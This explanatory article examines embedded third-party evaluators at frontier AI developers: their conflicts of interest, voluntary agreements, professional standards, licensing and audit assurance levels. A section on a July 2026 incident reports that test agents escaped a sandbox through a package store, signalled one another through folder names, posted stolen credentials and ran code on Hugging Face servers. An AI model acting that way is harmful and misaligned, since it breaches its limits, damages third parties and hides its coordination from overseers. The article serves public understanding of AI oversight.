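# Government-Accredited Auditors for Frontier AI and the Conflicts of Interest in Embedded Evaluation

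## What embedded evaluation is and why its independence is disputed

In embedded evaluation, people from an outside organisation work for a period inside a frontier AI developer, with access to its internal systems and staff, and then report on the safety of its models and practices. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, and by the end of November both companies had agreed terms with several. People disagree about how far to trust the resulting reports, because evaluators need the company's consent to get access, the company pays some of them, and it usually keeps some say over what they publish.

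### Testing a model and auditing a company

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or, as a separate job, examines its safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that researchers test a model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing the responses, either to learn what it can do (in hacking or biology, for example) or to catch bad behaviour such as lying. Before embedding became a public issue, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments in roughly these terms, as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to claims about capabilities and safeguards.

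An audit checks a company's systems, controls or claims against a stated standard and ends in a reported conclusion. Auditors examine documents and logs and interview people. The evaluator METR came closer to this kind of work in October 2025, when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. It read unredacted internal material, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. The difference between auditing a company and testing a model matters because a good test of a model reveals little about whether staff act on a warning.

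Outside testers have usually had a model for days or weeks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the model Astra before its release but got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Palisade Research's head of policy told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

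An embedded evaluator has more time and more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI, examining training, evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. The standard promised in September was higher because it called for employee-level access, meaning access comparable to that of the developer's own staff.

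Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so how they behave in a test is a weaker guide to how they behave elsewhere.

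Besides SecureBio, a few organisations need introducing:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), that measures what frontier models can do and reviews developers' accounts of the risks.
- Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, a behaviour that researchers call scheming.
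- Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that investigates how models behave and builds tools for others to do the same.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) credits it with a framework that sorts audits into four levels of assurance.
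- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests frontier models and their safeguards.

### The breach of July 2026 and what followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer by itself.) OpenAI described the sequence in a technical report. It was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off certain safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet access. But the agents could reach an internal store of software packages, and from 8 July they exploited a flaw in that store to get out. They also used the store to leave one another messages in the names of folders.

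The agents were trying to solve their test tasks, and Hugging Face looked like it might hold the solutions. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between then and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

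Several details of this account strengthened the case for outside oversight. OpenAI's staff had already been warned on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call team advised that the run need not stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An auditor of safety practices would want to examine a decision like the on-call team's, which a tester with only the finished model would never learn about. Such a tester would also not have seen the model that did most of the damage, an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Meta admitted, in the weeks after the attack, that their own models had also hacked real-world systems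 during testing.

The main events from there to the agreements of November were these:

- 21 July: OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' part in the breach.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published an analysis that OpenAI had confined to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).
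- 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.
- Mid-September: Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.
- September: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on private auditors of AI.
- 29 September: executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.
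- October: CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom blamed their contacts with outside evaluators, an account that OpenAI disputed.
- 15 October: Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* put at six people.
- 16 November: OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a laboratory that studies the internal workings of models.

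The last of these drew immediate criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

### Five sources of conflict

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when its goals or close relationships could bias what it reports. Most of the public argument is about money, but that is only one of five sources of conflict, and an evaluator free of one can still have the others.

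The most familiar conflict of interest is payment. In the client-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. CNBC reported that Anthropic is funding Accenture's embedded work directly, though Anthropic also said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this model to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Nonprofits that refuse fees may still take something of value. METR does not accept payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it uses their products without paying for all the computing power, and that this, together with its work on unreleased models,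 gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Access dependence means that an evaluator needs the developer's continuing goodwill to see what it must examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's auditor bills, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This can happen even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot with OpenAI, but it hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment on terms the two have yet to settle, and it will write its first report while those terms are still unsettled. Transluce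 has promised to publish which of its requests for access OpenAI declined, which offers some protection. Government evaluators also depend on access. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a way around the safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final configuration to check the fix.

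An evaluator may also have other business with the developer. Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group that sells AI to large companies, and TechInformed's *Accenture, Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30,000 employee training program* described plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's model. A harsh report could put that partnership at risk, a larger stake than the evaluation fee. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out in connection with this contract that the evaluators' open letter of autumn 2026 asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

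Personal ties include shares, friendships, and past or future jobs. METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before he co-founded Guidelight, a member of the evaluators' association. Future jobs are harder to police, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1's employment check misses pending offers. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. Shares are the easiest tie to remove, since a person can sell them. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the right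 expertise will probably have met the people under review. I don't think every such tie biases an evaluator in the company's favour, though. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and he complains in the same NPR report that the companies can almost dictate terms.

Embedding also adds a personal tie, because evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff may come to like them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in an interview for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

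Companies can also control what evaluators publish after they have reached their conclusions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. SecureBio, in the lowest, needs the company's approval before it publishes. METR, in the highest, does not, although Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing results on models that exist only inside the company, which included the model that drove most of the July breach.

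### Registration, accreditation, licence and statutory powers

Proposals to deal with these conflicts by law often use four terms as if they meant the same thing.

Registration is entry on an official list. It shows who an auditor is, and perhaps who owns it, but not that it is competent. One of the two California laws creates such a registry.

Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that an auditor meets standards of competence and independence. Unlike a registry, it therefore requires a set of standards. California's other law provides for standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the term in American bills and laws for government-recognised private auditors of AI.

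Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in June 2025 that government should license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Because the state can revoke the licence, an auditor has a reason to be strict that does not depend on the client.

Statutory powers are powers given by law, such as the power to demand documents, enter premises, order corrections or impose fines. They bind the developer, whereas registration, accreditation and licensing govern the auditor. If a developer refuses to give a licensed auditor the logs of a training run, and the auditor has no legal power to demand them, the auditor can only protest, record the refusal or resign.

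MINT Research reports that Illinois has passed a law that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028. Such a duty ensures that an audit takes place, but it doesn't determine who chooses the auditor or what the auditor may demand.

Comparisons with other industries blur these lines. Infobae reports that Anthropic likened its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners answer to a regulator and have legal authority, whereas METR's team is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

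### The positions and the questions between them

Supporters of voluntary agreements would let developers and evaluators settle terms by contract and learn from the results. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation yet exist and that it hopes to help establish them (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Others want the evaluators' profession to set the rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has begun to do this with AEF-1. Fathom and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, favour private auditors licensed by the government. Under a more demanding scheme, the state would assign the auditor and give it legal powers, so the developer could not choose or refuse it.

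Sceptics doubt that auditing can work at all, partly for reasons unrelated to auditors' honesty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to conclude much from test results about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Even an incorruptible auditor would miss problems if the tests were poor.

These positions overlap in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI, which run the voluntary schemes, both endorsed the California bills. Where their supporters do part company, much of the disagreement turns on four questions of fact:

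1. Do auditors favour the companies that choose and pay them? If they do, a licence that leaves the choice and the bill with the developer inherits the weakness of a private contract.
2. What have AI companies actually let outside evaluators see and publish? The more they have withheld, the weaker the case for relying on their consent.
3. Do inspectors stationed inside a company stay independent? This bears on state inspectors as well as invited ones, since both sit among the people they are checking.
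4. Does government accreditation keep auditors honest? Private auditing under licence depends on a yes, and other industries have tried it for long enough to supply evidence.

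## The case for embedding evaluators by voluntary agreement

Supporters of voluntary agreements mainly argue that contracts are faster than legislation. A developer and an evaluator can sign a contract within weeks, while Illinois, which has already passed its audit law, will not require audits until 2028. Anthropic, the most active supporter, wants evaluators at work while legislators decide what to require. It treats the early contracts as trials, not as a substitute for legislation.

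### What Amodei and Altman promised

The present round of agreements began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of 12 September 2026. Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He came to this view because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of similar but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

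Amodei proposed that frontier developers admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that governments finally seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and he committed the company to it immediately. Anthropic would give a team of outsiders, "such as METR", ongoing and "employee-like" access. The team would check whether Anthropic keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend). It would examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

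The rest of Amodei's plan depends on this step. A company that agrees to slow down needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too, and it can't learn that from the rivals' own reports. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

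Altman replied on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them. Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence". OpenAI took longer than Anthropic to act on the promise, announcing its agreements with four evaluators in mid-November.

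### Why begin with contracts

"Passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly," Amodei wrote. Anthropic's record supports the first point. It named an evaluator six days after the essay, and within five weeks, six METR staff had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. If Amodei is roughly right about the next 6 to 12 months, auditors who arrive in 2028 will miss the period that worries him most.

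Supporters also point out that legislators have no standard to adopt. A law requiring embedding would have to specify which systems an evaluator may open and what it may publish, and almost nobody has experience of either. Anthropic has for some time voluntarily let two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test its safeguards. It concluded from this that testers do better work when they have fuller access to its systems. Anthropic is judging its own programme, but its conclusion deserves some credit because regulators could use it to demand more access. OpenAI likewise counts developers' voluntary commitments to the White House among the building blocks of a future federal framework.

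The lack of a standard is a weaker reason for delay than it looks, though, because a legislature could require developers to admit evaluators now and leave an agency to write the detailed rules as experience builds up. California has already passed a law providing for auditor standards that did not yet exist.

Secrecy gives companies a more serious reason to prefer contracts. An evaluator with an employee's access might be able to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Evaluators also learn things that competitors would pay for. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets and believes that some other information would help malicious actors.

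A contract lets a company fit its precautions to the evaluator. METR's team works under binding agreements, and even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture from the team because evaluators may also work for other developers, but it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The two companies have discussed stricter measures with evaluators, including having company employees watch the embedded teams as they work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

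These precautions can make an evaluation less thorough. A person familiar with past dealings between the companies and evaluators told Reuters that judging a risk can require information the developer regards as crucial intellectual property. Under a contract, the developer has a large say in whether the evaluator sees it. Staff may also speak less freely if a colleague is watching the evaluator. The day before Anthropic announced the team's arrival, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. A statute could also protect secrets by making it an offence for an evaluator to leak them, so the need for secrecy is a stronger reason for careful rules than for voluntary ones.

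### The Accenture contract

On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will assess the alignment of Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and red-team them (deliberately try to make them misbehave).

Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access "comparable to an employee's". They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and talk directly to staff. By mid-October, only METR had the access Amodei had promised, although Anthropic had named another evaluator first. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited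 access and publication rights.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area". That forecast doesn't show how much Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation itself. Anthropic intends to keep training and releasing frontier models while Faculty conducts its evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

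Anthropic pays Accenture directly and justifies this by citing the work's importance and urgency. In the long term, it says, "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces that view to a policy framework the company published in June. Until such sources exist, Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators. METR, for instance, covers its own costs with donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations and money from public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

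Under a plan published by Tech Policy Press, developers would pay into a common fund with an independent manager, as the nonprofit Meridian Institute once was for the AI Safety Fund. The fund would define who qualifies as an independent assessor, for example by requiring a record of red-teaming and strong internal security, and would specify approved evaluation methods. An assessor paid from this fund would have less to lose by displeasing any one developer, but would still need that developer's permission to work on site.

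### The White House Accord

On 29 September the voluntary approach gained presidential backing. The White House had met the leading AI companies in early August to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported. Eight weeks later President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control, which the National Law Review describes:

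1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that might hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
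4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the reports of the internal team and the external auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already use versions of this arrangement. The National Law Review gives two reasons it might suit AI. Developers know things about their systems that regulators don't, and a duty to have effective controls may stay useful longer than rules about how to build a model. The board committee matters because a company can face strong financial pressure to release a model quickly, even when testers have found unresolved risks. Directors whose job is to oversee management are better placed to resist that pressure than a safety team that reports to management.

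These layers could have added checks on how OpenAI handled the June alert, before the breach. Under the Accord, a separate internal team would have had reason to review the on-call team's advice to let the run continue, an outside auditor would have checked whether the system for raising alerts worked, and both would have reported to directors. It is unclear whether anyone would have acted in time, because the agents reached Hugging Face less than two weeks after the alert.

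But the Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It carries no penalties, no federal agency supervises compliance, and the government does not certify auditors. The Accord also doesn't define an independent auditor, set any qualifications, methods or reporting requirements, or require companies to publish the audit reports. A signatory could therefore hire any firm it liked, keep the report private and announce that it had passed. The external auditor doesn't have to be embedded either, so the Accord requires less than Amodei and Altman had promised two weeks earlier.

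Its supporters can answer that a one-page agreement could not be expected to settle such details. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

### The company picks its own examiner

Before any of these pledges, a commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system". Embedding partly answers that complaint, because outsiders can now check what a company discloses. But the company still chooses those outsiders and, in Accenture's case, pays them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic announced the payment in the same text in which it said funding should come from elsewhere.

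By then, Accenture also did a lot of other business with Anthropic. In March 2024, Accenture (2024) announced it would train more than 1,400 engineers to specialise in using Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud service. On 9 December 2025, the two companies began a multi-year partnership and set up their joint business group. The deal made Anthropic one of Accenture's "select strategic partners" (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic also said it would supply Claude Code, its programming tool, to tens of thousands of Accenture developers, which Stanciuc reports is the tool's largest deployment. The two companies have since launched Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity product. On its website, Accenture invites clients to adopt Anthropic's models "with less risk" by using its "ready-made bench of Claude experts".

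Accenture is therefore a large customer of Anthropic and earns money by installing Claude for other companies. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, the report could hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture fails the open letter's condition on other commercial business, which more than 100 researchers endorsed on the day of the announcement. The choice of Accenture also seems to conflict with Anthropic's own requirements. When METR's team arrived in October, Anthropic said that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

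Accenture still has some strengths as an evaluator. Anthropic values its knowledge of how businesses use AI. Accenture also relies on Claude for its own programming and recommends it to clients, so it has good reason to want to know about the model's faults, but less reason to want the public to know. It might therefore test diligently but be reluctant to publish what it finds, which is a problem when the main purpose of embedding is to let outsiders verify a company's claims. Accenture has many other clients, though, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small evaluator that depends on a few contracts.

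The companies' main reply is that no single evaluator will have a monopoly. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the Accenture contract is non-exclusive, so Anthropic will work with other evaluators and Accenture will serve other developers. By mid-October Anthropic had added METR and SecureBio and was talking to Hugging Face.

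Several evaluators can keep one another honest. If Faculty passed a model and METR then described a serious flaw in it, readers would want to know why Faculty had missed it, and Faculty would write its report knowing this. But this works only if the evaluators examine some of the same things and can publish what they find. Anthropic sets different levels of access and publication for each, and SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report while METR's review is much broader. Anthropic also selects all of them, and a company that wanted a favourable verdict could choose only lenient evaluators. Critics already suspect favouritism even when the evaluator isn't paid. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors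 and staff.

Anthropic's other reply is that evaluators do not reduce its accountability. "The safety of our models remains our responsibility," it wrote. This addresses the separate worry that a developer might blame its evaluators when something goes wrong, but it does not give the evaluators any more reason to be strict.

### How far other developers have gone

Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-level access, while other large companies have mostly offered general support. Google, Meta and xAI accepted the Accord's looser commitment to an external auditor or evaluator. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also publicly supported Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but set out no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They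 Started*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, welcomed embedded evaluators and warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said each company is responsible for its own product and should not release it without confidence in it.

This unevenness is especially a problem for Amodei's plan. If he wants evaluators to show that every company is slowing down, one company that admits no evaluators can undo the arrangement, and the careful companies lose ground to it. Voluntary agreements cannot solve this problem, because the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to sign. Amodei seems to accept this. In his September essay, he called on governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's commitment. Some months earlier, The Decoder reported, he had asked for mandatory testing by qualified third parties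 and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the US aviation regulator does with aircraft.

A company that has consented before can also stop consenting. ITPro reported that Anthropic had withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, the first time the institute had not taken part in the company's pre-release testing. No contract or law allowed the institute to compel Anthropic to give it access. In November, when METR's team had been inside Anthropic for about a month, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should cover embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

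## The case for independence rules set by the evaluators' own profession

An evaluator that dislikes a developer's terms can turn the work down, but the developer can then offer the same terms to another evaluator. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they agreed in advance which terms they would all refuse. Supporters of professional rules want evaluators to write shared standards, raise their money outside the AI industry and disclose any remaining conflicts of interest. Evaluators can do all this without waiting for a licensing law.

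Evaluators have some leverage because a developer invites them in largely to make its own claims more credible. A favourable report does the developer little good if other researchers think the evaluator is too close to the company.

Researchers worried about how companies choose evaluators well before Amodei proposed embedding evaluators. In a March 2024 open letter, quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), they asked AI companies to protect good-faith safety research from legal action. They also wanted independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, partly so that companies would not select their own evaluators.

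### The letter of 18 September 2026

On the day Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, more than 100 researchers, including Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Jefferson Public Radio later reported more than 200 signatories, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

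The letter sets the conditions below. The Straits Times quoted the first three, which the signatories call a minimum, and Jefferson Public Radio reported the rest.

1. Frontier developers do not own or govern the evaluator.
2. The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them.
3. The evaluator accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.
4. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
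5. The evaluator discloses its conflicts of interest and takes steps to reduce them.
6. Developers admit several evaluators and give all of them the access that their own safety staff have.

The ownership rule stops a developer from setting up an evaluator it controls or putting its own executives on an evaluator's board. But it applies to the organisation, not the people in it. An evaluator that no developer owns may still employ people who hold shares in a developer, and its donors may include a developer's investors.

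The condition on other business would have ruled out Accenture, which earns money by installing Claude for its clients. It does less about future business, since a consultancy with no AI companies as clients could still hope to win some after its report came out, and would know that a harsh report wouldn't help. Somebody must also define "significant", because a very large firm could describe a contract worth tens of millions of dollars as minor.

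The ban on contingent payment is the weakest of the six. It prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable verdict, but it allows flat fees, so Anthropic can go on paying Accenture directly. An auditor paid a flat fee still needs to be hired again. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry of an auditor who has published an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" That worry can influence an auditor even if the contract doesn't mention findings. A ban on all fees would have dealt with it, but would have left the work to the few organisations that have donors.

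Evaluators' editorial control matters most to the public, because without it the developer can suppress an honest finding. The Indian Express reported that on 5 October, more than two weeks after the letter, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. It also reported that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators that are new to it, which violates the condition. OpenAI says it seeks only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

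An evaluator can let companies redact its report and still keep editorial control if readers can tell whether the redactions changed the result. When METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but "had no editorial control", according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opened with a statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But editorial control doesn't stop an evaluator from leaving things out for fear of losing access, and readers can't see those omissions.

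Disclosure is meant for ties that evaluators cannot easily cut, such as friendships with people at the companies they examine. A reader who learns of a friendship can treat the report with more caution, but cannot know how much more is warranted.

The last condition does the most to reduce access dependence. If every evaluator receives the same access as safety staff, a developer cannot reward a lenient one with more. Equal access also lets evaluators check one another's work. The developers' worry about leaks has some basis, though. METR's *Updates* page reports two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with an employee's access would hold much more sensitive information that attackers could steal.

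Even an evaluator that met every condition would need the developer to invite it back. The 2024 letter was stronger on this point because independent reviewers would have handled applications.

### The AI Evaluator Forum

The AI Evaluator Forum took on the job of turning principles into requirements that a reader can check. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the notice for the forum's launch event in San Diego, describes it as a network of independent evaluation organisations "working in the public interest". The forum planned to release a new standard for independent evaluations at the event. METR's *Careers* page says that METR contributed to the forum's standard, AEF-1, and to another called STREAM.

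Evaluators know where evaluations go wrong, and AEF-1 benefits from that knowledge. For example, its guidance on how long an evaluation takes lets a reader see that SecureBio had about a fifth of the usual minimum time when it tested Astra.

The drawback is that evaluators are writing rules for themselves. The two gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, on donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies and on pending job offers, both favour evaluators. Organisations that depend on donations have an obvious reason to be lenient with donors, and their staff have a reason to protect their job prospects. This doesn't prove that the gaps were deliberate. The forum could close both by amending the standard, which should be quicker than amending a statute. Its willingness to do so would be a good test of whether the profession can regulate itself.

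### How much an auditor must see

An independent evaluator may still know too little to vouch for a model. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that independent auditors can typically use only a model's public interface and rarely see its training data, code or documentation. They tend to examine a model in isolation, and each developer measures risk differently, so audits are hard to compare.

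Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding paper of AVERI, tries to solve this with a common scale. Its 48 authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so it is partly the profession's own work. They hold that an audit needs deep and secure access to non-public information, and they define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much confidence an audit can justify:

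- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of a particular system and resembles the best of current practice. The auditor sees some internal information but relies heavily on what the company tells it. It can conclude that the system behaved in a certain way during the audit and that the company's claims fit the evidence supplied.
- **AAL-2** extends the audit from the system to the company. The auditor sees more internal information and takes less on trust, so it can also judge how the organisation manages risk.
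- **AAL-3** requires safeguards against a company that is trying to mislead its auditor. The auditor's conclusions therefore depend much less on the company's honesty.
- **AAL-4** makes verification continuous and gives the strongest protection against deception. An auditor could report that a company is keeping its commitments now, rather than that it kept them during a visit.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two higher levels need methods that nobody has yet developed.

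METR had unusually good access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2025. Even so, it acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not have held up against a developer determined to game the review. An auditor in that position can tell the public a good deal about a company that is honest, but cannot confirm that the company is honest.

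This complicates Amodei's plan, which needs evaluators to reassure rivals about one another. AAL-1 and AAL-2 do not cover a company with a strong motive to cheat.

The levels also protect evaluators from having their work oversold. If auditors always stated the level they had worked at, a company could not easily present a few weeks of testing as a full inspection. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that the access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method, so developers would also have to acknowledge the limits they impose.

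Moving up the scale makes an auditor less independent, because each higher level requires more cooperation from the developer and more time among its staff. Unless someone other than the developer guarantees access, a more thorough auditor also depends more on the developer.

### METR's money

METR, the best-known example of an evaluator that relies on outside funding, takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. When it cannot remove a conflict, its policy is to disclose it in the relevant report.

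METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. With so many sources of funding, it could probably survive losing any one of them.

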